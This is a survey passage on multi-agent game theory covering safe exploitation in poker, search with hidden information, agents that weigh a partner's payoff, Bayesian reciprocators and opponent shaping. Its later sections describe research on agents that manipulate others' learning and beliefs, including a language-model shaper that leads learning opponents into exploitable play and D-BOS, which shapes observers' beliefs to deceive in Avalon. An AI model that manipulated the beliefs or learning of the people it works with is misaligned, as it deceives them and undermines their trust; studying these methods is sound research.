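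The certificate caps the agent's expected loss per hand, relative to the value of the game, against any opponent, including one that knows the agent's strategy and adapts to it. Bad luck can still cause larger losses, and the certificate doesn't guarantee a gain. It is also weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee, which allows no expected loss over a whole match. A cap of 0.15 chips per hand allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands.

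Because the check does not use the opponent model, it also protects against feints. One test opponent pretended to have an exploitable habit, waited for the agent to respond, and then played the best reply to the agent's new strategy. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, while a version without the cap lost 1.25. Alon and colleagues' anomaly tests, by contrast, protect the agent only after the opponent's behaviour starts to look wrong.

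The method's main weakness is that it needs a lot of evidence. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the agent needs roughly 1,000 observations to confirm the habit, but a match of 800 hands gave it only 40 to 155 observations of each kind of situation. Among the 12 opponents with small deviations, the agent confirmed a habit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em, it gained nothing from three opponents whose blunders were worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

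An agent could deliberately seek out such situations, but it can lose money doing so. One method in Li and Huang's comparison occasionally tried an exploit to see whether it made money, and it lost to three of the 24 opponents. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, a 2026 paper on gathering evidence about opponents, requires every strategy the agent plays, including those it uses to learn about the opponent, to keep its worst-case payoff above a fixed level.

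### Learning to exploit without a guarantee

Neural networks can learn to recognise and exploit weak players without solving a new game for each one. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained one such network on Leduc hold'em. The network first learned to predict opponents' actions, then to imitate a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to each opponent. Training gave the best response more weight when the opponent was more exploitable.

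Against 12 opponents not used in its training, StratFormer gained an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard bet) per hand over an equilibrium player. Much of this gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against which it gained 0.821. The average for the other 11 was about 0.04. It did worse than the equilibrium player against four opponents, and lost 0.171 against one that called too often. Caen and colleagues think the network bluffed too much against this opponent, which rarely folded.

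StratFormer did 0.05 worse per hand against an equilibrium opponent than an equilibrium strategy would have done. Caen and colleagues describe this as near-equilibrium safety, but the test doesn't measure exploitability. An equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to punish mistakes, so even a player who always shows heads in matching pennies breaks even against one. The paper gives no bound on what a hostile opponent could win from StratFormer.

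*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) also has no worst-case guarantee. Its network reads the full record of earlier hands instead of summary statistics. In Leduc hold'em, it won about 1 big blind per hand from a set of weak players, twice as much as a similar network that couldn't see earlier hands. It also held its own against equilibrium opponents.

### Searching when beliefs depend on strategies

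Leduc hold'em is small enough to solve as a whole. In a larger game, a planner has to search forward from the current position, and hidden information makes this harder than in chess.

Suppose there are 2 chips in the pot. The opponent is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one, and the planner's hand is between the two. The opponent can bet 1 chip, and the planner can then call or fold. If it calls, it wins 3 chips against a weak hand or loses 1 against a strong hand. If the opponent doesn't bet, the better hand takes the pot.

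At equilibrium, the opponent bets with every strong hand and a third of its weak ones. A bet therefore means a strong hand 75% of the time, and calling and folding both have an expected payoff of 0. A search that starts from the bet and treats the 75% as fixed rates the two equally, so it might always fold. But an opponent who knew this would bet with all its weak hands and take the pot every time. To remove the incentive to bluff, the planner has to call two-thirds of the time.

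The search can't discover this because the opponent's punishment, bluffing more often, happens before the position where the search begins. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that the best strategy in one part of an imperfect-information game can depend on strategies in parts that the players never reach. Milec and colleagues describe a standard solution, which is to add earlier choices to the start of the search. In this example, the opponent would decide again which hands to bet.

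Pitliya and colleagues' planner doesn't have this choice in its tree because it uses a fixed model of how the other agent plans. It could correctly infer what past bets meant and still choose a policy that changes what future bets mean.

A second difficulty arises when the planner can search only a few moves ahead and has to estimate what happens after that. Earlier methods for exploiting weak players in large games assumed that both sides would play perfectly from that point on, so they missed any mistakes the opponent would make later.

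Milec and colleagues illustrate this with Battleships on a two-by-two board, where each player hides one single-cell ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left cell last, so a player who hides its ship there always wins. An earlier method that searched one or two opponent moves ahead couldn't detect the benefit and did no better than the value of the game, 0.25.

Their own method found the winning placement while looking only one move ahead. Where the search stops, each player picks from a short list of complete strategies for the rest of the game. In the branch where the opponent follows the model, the model replaces the opponent's list, so the restricted response can account for the opponent's mistakes after the search stops.

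In Leduc hold'em, the method won 2.3 and 4.2 per hand from two opponents whose mistakes came late, compared with 1 for the earlier method. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the results were much closer, at 2.54 to 2.48. The method also found the right placement in five-by-five Battleships, which has more than 10<sup>50</sup> possible histories.

The evidence that the method is safe is weaker. Milec and colleagues proved that an idealised version finds the exact restricted Nash response if the lists contain every strategy worth considering. But the method couldn't find an unexploitable strategy in Leduc hold'em when the focal agent's list had only two strategies, even with *p* set for complete caution. The method also has to be given the opponent model.

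### Where the guarantee ends

Equilibrium play is safe in a two-player zero-sum game because an opponent can gain only what the focal agent loses and all equilibrium strategies are equally safe. In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2016) sees no compelling theoretical justification for equilibrium play outside such games.

In Chicken, for example, the equilibrium strategy of daring two-thirds of the time earns only 0.33 against a driver who always dares, while yielding guarantees at least 1.

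Adding a third player can remove the guarantee even in a zero-sum game. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss coins, they are in equilibrium and each averages 0. But if two of them secretly agree to show the same side, the third pays 2 half the time and so loses an average of 1 per round. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to show heads every time, but a player who does this while the other two show tails loses 2 every round. Jeary and Turrini note that it is still an open question which strategy is optimal in games with several players, even very small ones.

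A planner in a mixed-motive game can still protect its security level by playing its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini propose a method that weighs the planner's confidence in its prediction against the risk it is willing to take. The bounds of Li, Handina and colleagues also extend to mixed-motive games, with the maximin strategy as the safe option.

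But in a mixed-motive game, an opponent that pursues its own interests is not usually trying to hurt the planner. In Chicken, a driver who is sure that the other will dare will yield. A planner that prepares only for a driver who wants to hurt it will always yield, which guarantees it a payoff of 1 but lets a rival get 5.

*Safe Equilibrium* (a 2022 paper) extends the restricted Nash response to such games by having the opponent pursue its own payoff whenever it departs from the model. This is more realistic, but it brings back the problem of several equilibria. Suppose the planner models the other driver as yielding 90% of the time, and *p* is 0.2. The modified game then has one equilibrium in which the planner dares and another in which it yields, so the planner still has to guess which one the other driver expects.

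Equilibrium play can also miss joint gains, as mutual defection does in the prisoner's dilemma.

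## Predicting a partner and caring about its outcome

A planner can reach joint gains more easily if it values its partner's payoff as well as its own. Pitliya and colleagues' planner uses its partner's preferences only to predict the partner's moves. The difference between predicting a partner and valuing its payoff is easy to miss in cooperative tasks, because an agent that predicts its partner well usually ends up helping it. Albarracin and colleagues built agents in which the two can be switched on separately.

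### A weight on the other's payoff

Their agents score each action by blending two expected free energies:

G = (1 − λ) · G(self) + λ · G(other)

In these simulations, G(self) is the negative of the agent's own expected payoff, and G(other) is the negative of its partner's. An agent with λ = 0 is entirely selfish, one with λ = 0.5 values both payoffs equally, and one with λ = 1 cares only about its partner's. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0).

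How much concern does an agent need before it cooperates? Suppose it thinks that its partner will cooperate with probability *p*.

| Agent's move | Agent's expected payoff | Partner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3*p* | 5 − 2*p* |
| Defect | 1 + 4*p* | 1 − *p* |

Cooperating costs the agent 1 + *p* and gives its partner an extra 4 − *p*. The agent is indifferent when (1 − λ)(1 + *p*) = λ(4 − *p*), which simplifies to

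λ = (*p* + 1) / 5

The agent cooperates if its concern for its partner, λ, is above a threshold. This threshold is 0.4 if the partner is certain to cooperate but only 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. An agent with a λ of 0.3 therefore cooperates when it expects defection and defects when it expects cooperation, which is the opposite of reciprocating.

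Whether expecting cooperation makes an agent more willing to cooperate depends on the payoffs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) compares the temptation to defect on a cooperator (here 5 − 3 = 2) with the fear of cooperating with a defector (1 − 0 = 1). When the fear is larger, expecting cooperation makes an agent more willing to cooperate. For example, if mutual cooperation paid 4 and mutual defection 3, the threshold for λ would be (3 − 2*p*)/5, and an agent with a λ of 0.4 would cooperate only if it thought its partner was more than 50% likely to do so. Two such agents could settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on their expectations of each other. Hashidate also finds that an agent with too little confidence in its beliefs may defect even when those beliefs are correct and favour cooperation.

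Most people seem to have less concern for strangers than these thresholds require. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person. Most gave their own payoff about nine times as much weight as the other person's. That corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.1, and an agent with that λ would defect whatever it expected its partner to do. The conversion is approximate because participants also disliked being ahead, which should make them less willing to defect on a cooperator.

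In a zero-sum game, the partner's payoff is minus the agent's own, so the blend reduces to 1 − 2λ times the agent's own payoff. With a λ of 0.3, an agent that chooses by softmax plays as if its precision had fallen to 40%. With a λ of 0.5 it doesn't care who wins, and with a λ of 0.6 it tries to lose. In Chicken, concern makes a planner yield more readily. A planner without concern yields if it thinks the other driver is more than two-thirds likely to dare, and a λ of 0.25 lowers that threshold to one-third.

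### Prediction alone and concern alone

Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The self-interested agent had a λ of 0 and used a fixed rule to predict its partner from past moves. The prediction-only agent also had a λ of 0, but learned during play how inclined its partner was to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocated, how consistent it was and how much it cared. The caring agent learned in the same way and had a λ of 0.6, so it valued its partner's payoff one and a half times as much as its own. All agents looked one move ahead. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 100 rounds each.

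| Pair | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested agents | 0% | 100% |
| Two prediction-only agents | 0% | 96% |
| Two caring agents | 95% | 0% |

The payoffs largely guarantee the first two results, because defecting is always best for a selfish agent that looks only one move ahead. The comparison shows that predicting a partner doesn't give an agent a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't test whether selfish agents that plan further ahead would find one.

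Learning about the partner made a difference for agents that already had some concern for the partner's outcome. When both agents had a λ of 0.3, mutual cooperation rose from 1.5% of rounds without learning to 19.5% with it. At a λ of 0.4 it rose from 28.5% to 53%, and at 0.5 it stayed at about 83%.

When a caring agent met a selfish one of either kind, it kept cooperating while its partner defected. The caring agent earned about 0 per round and its partner about 5, a gap of 4.99. The caring agent could have earned 1 per round by defecting, so it gave up about 1 per round by cooperating, much less than the gap. The paper reports an "exploitability" of 1.00 for these pairs, by which it means the difference between the two agents' cooperation rates, not how much an ideal opponent could win.

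In another test, the caring agent faced a partner that always defected. It cooperated and earned nothing, even though it forecast the partner's moves almost perfectly, with an average squared error of 0.001. At a λ of 0.6, giving the partner 5 is worth 3 to the agent, while mutual defection is worth only 1. This choice is reasonable if the agent's designers value the partner's welfare for its own sake, but if they added concern to obtain mutual cooperation, it has failed.

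One way to protect a caring agent is to have both agents exchange part of their actual rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures how much of their own rewards agents can keep while still making cooperation worthwhile. In this prisoner's dilemma they can keep 60%. If each hands over the other 40%, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 2 instead of 0, and the defector gets 3, no more than it would have got by cooperating. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies the same measure to games whose state changes over time. In the hardest cases, each of *n* agents can keep only 1/*n* of its rewards, so every agent in effect works for the total. But the exchange works only if a selfish agent is willing or obliged to take part.

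### Looking further ahead

Albarracin and colleagues also let agents plan several moves ahead. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated in 47.0% of rounds when it looked one move ahead and in 94.7% when it looked two moves ahead. Its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93.

The threshold formula suggests that the short-sighted agent was alternating between cooperating and defecting. After it cooperates, it expects tit-for-tat to cooperate, which puts the threshold at 0.4. Its λ of 0.3 is below that, so it defects. It then expects tit-for-tat to defect, which lowers the threshold to 0.2, so it cooperates again. Strict alternation would mean cooperating in 50% of rounds and earning 2.5 on average, both close to the reported figures.

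An agent that looks two moves ahead can see that its current move determines tit-for-tat's next one. The table shows the agent's own payoffs when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate.

| Plan | This round | Next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Cooperate twice | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defect twice | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The best plan starts with cooperation and leaves defection for later, but the agent replans every round, so it keeps putting off the defection. The payoffs are purely selfish, so an agent with λ = 0 and an accurate model of tit-for-tat would cooperate too. Demekas and colleagues' selfish agents also learned to cooperate.

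Looking ahead instead slightly reduced mutual cooperation when the partner was another caring agent. The researchers paired an agent that looked up to three moves ahead with a partner that had the same λ but looked only one move ahead. Mutual cooperation fell from 19.5% to 14.1% of rounds at a λ of 0.3, and from 52.9% to 46.1% at 0.4. It barely changed at 0.5 and above.

The difference lies in how the partner responds. In the agent's learned model of tit-for-tat, cooperating instead of defecting raised the chance that the partner would cooperate in the next round by 99 percentage points. When caring agents played each other, the correlation between one agent's move and its partner's next move was slightly negative and close to zero. This fits the threshold formula, since a caring partner needs a higher λ to cooperate when it expects cooperation. A planner that looks further ahead therefore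 finds little or no later benefit from cooperating with a caring partner now.

Some AI agents may also reciprocate only weakly. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how much five language models' choices in a repeated dilemma depended on each player's previous move. All five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, though for Claude the difference was modest. A selfish planner gains less from cooperating with a partner that responds less to its moves, however far ahead the planner looks.

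### Concern for partners of the same kind

Tit-for-tat uses a very simple rule to make cooperation conditional. Over 100 rounds against an unconditional defector, it earns 99 and the defector earns 104. An agent that always cooperated would earn 0, and the defector would earn 500.

But tit-for-tat has no theory of mind, so it treats an accidental defection like a deliberate one. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until the next mistake, and average 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving some defections at random, so it also forgives some deliberate ones.

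Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, replaced the fixed rule with an inference about the partner's motives. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, maximises

U = own payoff + *b* × partner's payoff

where *b* is the probability, in the agent's view, that its partner has this same utility function. It starts at 0.5. Even at its highest value of 1, it corresponds to a λ of only 0.5.

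In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and he gives if 3*b* is greater than 1, where *b* is the probability he assigns to Alice being a reciprocator too. Suppose *b* starts at 50%, and Bob assigns a 25% probability to Alice being selfish and 25% to her always helping. He also allows for a 5% chance of a mistake on any move. If he gives and Alice then keeps her money, *b* falls to 9% and he stops giving.

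Alice's refusal means something different if Bob kept his own money first, because a reciprocator who had just seen Bob refuse would probably refuse too. *b* then rises to 66%, so Bob gives on his next turn, which can restore cooperation if his refusal was a mistake. To make this distinction, he has to consider what Alice believes about him.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid a long chain of nested models by assuming that players know which events they have both seen. Bob then models Alice's beliefs as those of an outsider who had seen only those events.

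The agent also becomes more forgiving as it gets to know its partner. If Bob thought there was a 99% chance that Alice was a reciprocator and a 1% chance that she was selfish, a single refusal would lower *b* only to 84%, and he would keep giving.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations whose members tend to copy successful strategies. In one set of simulations, the costs, benefits and number of options changed with every interaction. The Bayesian Reciprocator became more common than selfish players and unconditional altruists when pairs interacted at least three times. With nine interactions per pair, it remained more common than selfish players until the chance of a mistaken action reached about 30%.

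In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed against rivals including unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, Pavlov and extortion strategies. It was the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested, but unconditional defection won when games were very short, mistakes were very frequent or the benefits of cooperation were very small. The Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated two to three times as many mistakes as the older cooperative strategies, which broke down when more than 10% of actions were mistakes.

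A strategy can spread through a population because it does well with its own copies, so these results don't mean that the Bayesian Reciprocator earns more than each rival in a direct contest. For example, an unconditional defector never earns less than its partner in a prisoner's dilemma.

Mistakes in perception do more damage than mistakes in action. If Alice mistakes Bob's gift for a refusal, she will refuse him in return. Bob assumes she saw the gift, so he concludes she is selfish. In the researchers' test population, where strangers met only once but everyone observed every interaction, selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong.

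The agent also gives almost no weight to its partner's payoff once it is confident that the partner is an unconditional altruist. It would therefore have no reason to keep cooperating with the caring agent of Albarracin and colleagues if it recognised that agent as an altruist. In practice it is slow to tell altruists from reciprocators, because both begin by cooperating.

### Copying the partner's inferred strategy

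In *Inferring to C or not to C*, Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023) studied Bayesian tit-for-tat, an agent that infers how its partner behaves but not what the partner wants. It estimates the probability *p* that the partner cooperates after the agent has cooperated, and the probability *q* that the partner cooperates after the agent has defected. Both are 0 for an unconditional defector, while for tit-for-tat *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. The agent starts by treating every combination of *p* and *q* as equally likely, updates its beliefs after each round and adopts the most probable combination as its own strategy.

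The researchers also tried a stingier version, which cooperates less often than its estimate suggests, and a more generous one, which cooperates more often. If the estimate of *p* is 0.8 and the partner has cooperated, a stingier player that cooperates 30% less often does so with probability 0.56, and a more generous player that defects 30% less often cooperates with probability 0.86.

When two players met repeatedly, Bayesian tit-for-tat earned more than partners whose *p* and *q* summed to more than 1, and less than those whose sum was below 1. Patra and colleagues explain this by treating it as a player that cooperates about half the time. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by one fixed amount and raises the partner's by another, so whichever player cooperates less earns more. The stingier version of Bayesian tit-for-tat therefore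 beat more partners, including all but the most selfish in long games, and the generous version beat fewer.

In a large population, a strategy also has to do well with its own copies. The researchers asked when a population using one strategy could resist a few newcomers using another. Stinginess helped when the benefit of cooperation was only twice what the cooperator gave up. When the benefit was ten times as large, stingy players lost too much by failing to cooperate with each other, and generous players did better. In long games, a population of Bayesian tit-for-tat players could keep out players who always defected, but a few Bayesian players couldn't take over a population of defectors.

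*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) added a shared resource that could be rich or poor. In the rich state, cooperation produced ten times what the cooperator gave up, compared with two times in the poor state. If either player defected in the rich state, the resource became poor. Depending on the version of the game, it recovered only if both players cooperated, if at least one did, or automatically.

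Bayesian tit-for-tat again resisted unconditional defectors, but unconditional cooperators and some strategies that played tit-for-tat in the rich state could invade it. The researchers attribute this to its performance against its own copies. Each player's first move is random, and each then tries to copy a partner that is still changing, so they sometimes defect on each other. Two such players get only half the gains of full cooperation, according to a rough calculation in the 2023 paper. The Bayesian Reciprocator has an advantage here because its starting belief of 0.5 makes it more likely to cooperate from the beginning.

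When the researchers simulated evolution from a population of defectors, adding Bayesian tit-for-tat raised cooperation and kept the resource rich more often. But they left out strategies that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat in the rich state, including the ones that could invade. So the simulations show that Bayesian tit-for-tat can establish cooperation among mostly selfish rivals, but they don't show that it would outlast ordinary tit-for-tat.

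### Partners that pretend or change

If an agent cares only about certain partners, selfish agents have a reason to imitate those partners. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can imitate the Bayesian Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, and that the Bayesian Reciprocator would detect an impostor after a few defections. This is a good defence if the stakes never change. In the example of Alice and Bob, an impostor would have to help Bob many times to make him 99% sure of her, and could then refuse him twice before he stopped giving.

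When the stakes vary, an impostor can help in small matters and wait for a large one to cheat. She might return ten small favours and then keep a sum worth more than all of them combined. The selfish players in the simulations never tried this, because they always chose whatever gave them the largest immediate reward.

Bayesian tit-for-tat has a similar weakness. It assumes that its partner's strategy is fixed, so a long record of cooperation delays its response to a betrayal.

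Separate estimates of confidence for each partner don't necessarily solve this problem. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea (2026) simulated an investor with four partners and a separate model of each. The investor can risk up to 5 units on a partner. It gains half of what it invests if the partner cooperates and loses all of it if the partner defects, so investing pays only if cooperation is more than two-thirds likely. When a partner's responses match the investor's predictions, the investor's confidence with that partner (its "precision") rises, and it commits more firmly to the plan it thinks best. After an abrupt betrayal, some of its earlier confidence continued to affect its choices.

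This confidence was strongly related to how predictable a partner was, but hardly related to how much the investor earned. Shah and Pashea intended this, since a partner that always defects is easy to predict and the investor should be confident in avoiding it. But the same measure would be a poor guide to how much an agent should care about its partner.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest using precision in roughly that way, with concern falling when a hostile partner makes the agent's predictions less reliable. But in their own test, the caring agent predicted the unconditional defector almost perfectly, so precision would not have lowered its concern. They also propose making λ depend on how much the partner seems to care in return. Their agent already estimates this but does not yet use it to adjust its own concern.

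## Influencing what the other agent learns and believes

Even a selfish agent gains when its partner cooperates, and it may be able to act in ways that lead the partner to learn to cooperate. Opponent shaping means acting to change how the other agent learns or what it believes, in order to get a higher payoff later. The "opponent" can be a partner or a rival.

### From a fixed agent to one that learns

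Tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule, so a planner can influence its next move but not its strategy. A learner changes its strategy in response to its payoffs, so the planner's behaviour in one match affects how the learner plays in all later ones. A naive learner adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff and treats the planner's strategy as fixed.

Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Suppose the focal agent always defects after a defection, and returns a cooperative move with probability *x*. The other agent cooperates with probability *y* in every round. Their average payoffs per round over a long match are

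V₁ = 1 + 4*y* − *xy* − *xy*² (focal agent)

V₂ = 1 + 4*xy* − *y* − *xy*² (other agent)

Both probabilities start at 0.5, and both agents are naive learners. The focal agent's payoff falls at a rate of 0.75 as *x* rises, so it lowers *x*. The focal agent still returns some of the other agent's cooperation, so the other agent's payoff rises at a rate of 0.5 as *y* rises, and the other agent raises *y*. If they learn equally fast, *x* soon drops to about 0.35. Cooperation then no longer benefits the other agent, so *y* falls too, and both end up defecting. At every step, each agent improved its own payoff given the other's current behavior.

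### Adding the other agent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that takes the other agent's learning into account. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(*x*, *y*). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*), its payoff after the other agent's next learning step. If the other agent is a naive learner with learning rate η, that step is

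Δ*y* = η · ∂V₂/∂*y*

For a small step, the focal agent's new payoff is approximately

V₁(*x*, *y*) + Δ*y* · ∂V₁/∂*y*

The focal agent can change this in two ways. Changing *x* affects its current payoff directly, and it also affects Δ*y*, because the other agent's incentive to cooperate depends on *x*. LOLA therefore changes *x* in proportion to

∂V₁/∂*x* + η · ∂V₁/∂*y* · ∂²V₂/∂*x*∂*y*

The first term is the ordinary gradient, which is −0.75 in the example. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂*y* is how much the focal agent gains as the other cooperates more, and ∂²V₂/∂*x*∂*y* is how much more attractive cooperation becomes for the other as the focal agent reciprocates more. Both equal 3 at the starting point, so the total is −0.75 + 9η. If the other agent's learning rate η is above about 0.083, the focal agent reciprocates more instead of less.

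Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each agent receives −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents' strategies matched tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for the naive learners. LOLA also helped in repeated matching pennies, where LOLA agents settled on choosing heads or tails with equal probability in almost every run, while naive learners kept responding to each other by switching from one predictable strategy to another.

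In a further test, an agent could not exploit LOLA by reasoning one level deeper and assuming that the other agent was itself using LOLA. Two ordinary LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each, but when one of them used the deeper version, it averaged −1.17 and the ordinary agent averaged −1.14.

### What later methods repaired

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. This is false when both agents use LOLA, because each expects the other to adapt and neither allows for the other's attempt to shape it. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant". *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) showed that it can push two agents away from a point where both would otherwise have stopped. That paper restores a term that LOLA had dropped, and blends LOLA with a more stable method that anticipates the other agent's step without trying to change it. COLA instead trains a neural network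 to find update rules for both agents that are consistent with each other. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) fixes a different problem, which is that LOLA's updates depend on how the designer expresses a strategy in numbers.

LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes two methods that look further ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) treats the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game. An outer program chooses the strategy for each match, and an inner program plays it. SHAPER merges the two programs into a single network whose memory carries over from match to match.

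Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, using Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Their shaper reads a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both sides defected. It plays five episodes of 20 rounds each. Its opponent learns after every episode, while the shaper learns only after all five, from its total payoff. The shaper led learning opponents into exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, and improved joint results in two games that reward coordination.

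Another problem is that LOLA's update uses the other agent's internal parameters, which a rival would not reveal. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating them from observed moves in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins and each loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. With full access to the parameters, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, this fell to about 60%, compared with 50% for random collecting.

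*LOQA* (2024) assumes instead that the other agent chooses by a softmax over the values of its actions, so the focal agent can shape it by changing those values. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reduces this to a simple rule. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average action. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the rule for any number of agents. With two agents, it replaces the focal agent's advantage A₁ with

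A₁ + *w* · (sum of the focal agent's past advantages) · A₂

where *w* is a positive weight and older advantages count for less. Suppose that *w* is 1, and that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the focal agent and 3 for the other. If the focal agent's past advantages add up to 0.5, cooperating scores 0.5, so the agent learns to do it more. If they add up to −0.5, cooperating scores −2.5. The rule thus works like a concern for the other's outcome that turns into hostility when things have been going badly.

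These results may be fragile. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce several methods before comparing them. Their reconstruction of Advantage Alignment failed in all six prisoner's dilemma runs. LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with the published settings and in none with the settings from the released code.

Lee and colleagues then had a program discover a shaping rule, called DUOS. After each match, a network takes the agent's own record (which situations arose, what the other agent did in them and what the agent earned) and uses it to adjust the agent's strategy. They trained the network to maximise payoff over 100 matches. During play, it doesn't need access to the other agent's parameters, payoffs or way of learning. DUOS had the best average score among methods tested on all five games, though it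 came first only in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Shaping beliefs

In many encounters, the other agent doesn't have time to learn a new strategy but does revise its beliefs, as the seller did after watching the buyer choose a fruit. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) applies the idea behind LOLA to these beliefs. Its method, D-BOS, is for games in which players have hidden roles and observers try to work out which role each player has.

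The observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so the effect of an action depends on how likely an agent with each role is to take it. Suppose that spies vote against a proposed team 60% of the time and loyal players 30%. If an observer initially gives the agent a 50% chance of being a spy, a vote against the team raises this to 67%. If spies voted against only 40% of the time, the same vote would raise it to 57%. The agent can therefore change what its actions reveal by changing its strategy.

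D-BOS uses this in three steps.

1. It predicts the beliefs of all the observers several moves ahead by repeating the update.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward the agent can expect when observers hold those beliefs.
3. The method works backwards through the updates to find which changes in the agent's strategy would lead to more valuable beliefs.

Nothing in the method says whether to hide or reveal a role. That depends on which beliefs the critic has found to be profitable.

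Sane and colleagues prove that D-BOS has the same mathematical structure as LOLA. In both, the focal agent can influence an internal state of the other agent, which is its parameters in LOLA and its belief in D-BOS. A belief over a few roles can be represented with only a few numbers, and its update rule is known. They also prove that if an observer's behaviour is a mixture of fixed responses to each possible role, weighted by its beliefs, the agent can influence that behaviour only through those beliefs.

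The theory assumes that observers interpret actions using the agent's actual strategy for each role. An observer with an outdated idea of how spies vote would draw different conclusions. The agent must also estimate what each observer sees, and errors in these estimates add up. If each error changes the logarithm of an action's probability by at most 0.05, the predicted belief about which of two roles the agent has can be wrong by up to about 2.5 percentage points after one step and 12 after five. The bound on the error in the shaping signal grows with the square of the number of steps and becomes much larger when an observer is nearly certain of a role.

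The researchers compared D-BOS with ordinary reinforcement learning and with an earlier method that adds a fixed reward for concealment. They used Avalon, in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players; Rescue-the-General, in which one team tries to kill a general before another rescues him; and a version of the Coin Game with three observers. The table gives averages and standard errors.

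| Method | Avalon, wins | Rescue-the-General, wins | Coin Game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 34% ± 3 | 10% ± 4 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Reward for concealment | 24% ± 10 | 5% ± 1 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, 1 step | 36% ± 11 | 19% ± 7 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps | 42% ± 9 | 21% ± 14 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps | 41% ± 4 | 7% ± 2 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, 1 step, separate view for each observer | 56% ± 5 | – | – |
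| D-BOS, 3 steps, separate view for each observer | 51% ± 1 | – | – |

The clearest gain came in Avalon when the agent predicted what each observer could see, instead of assuming they all saw what it saw. The one-step version won 49% to 65% of games in its three training runs, compared with 29% to 40% for ordinary learning. Most of the other differences are small compared with the standard errors. In Rescue-the-General, where observations are complex images, looking five steps ahead did worse than looking one or three, which is consistent with the error bound. In the Coin Game, the agent's role changed every episode and it could signal only by moving, so observers had little to learn from.

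Sane and colleagues call Avalon a mixed-motive setting because a spy has an ally to coordinate with as well as enemies to deceive. But the two teams' interests are directly opposed. Win rates also can't show how much of the gain came from deceiving enemies and how much from informing the ally. The results are therefore weak evidence about two agents whose interests partly overlap. The opponents trained alongside the agent, so its strategy might not work against unfamiliar opponents. The researchers did not compare D-BOS with LOLA.

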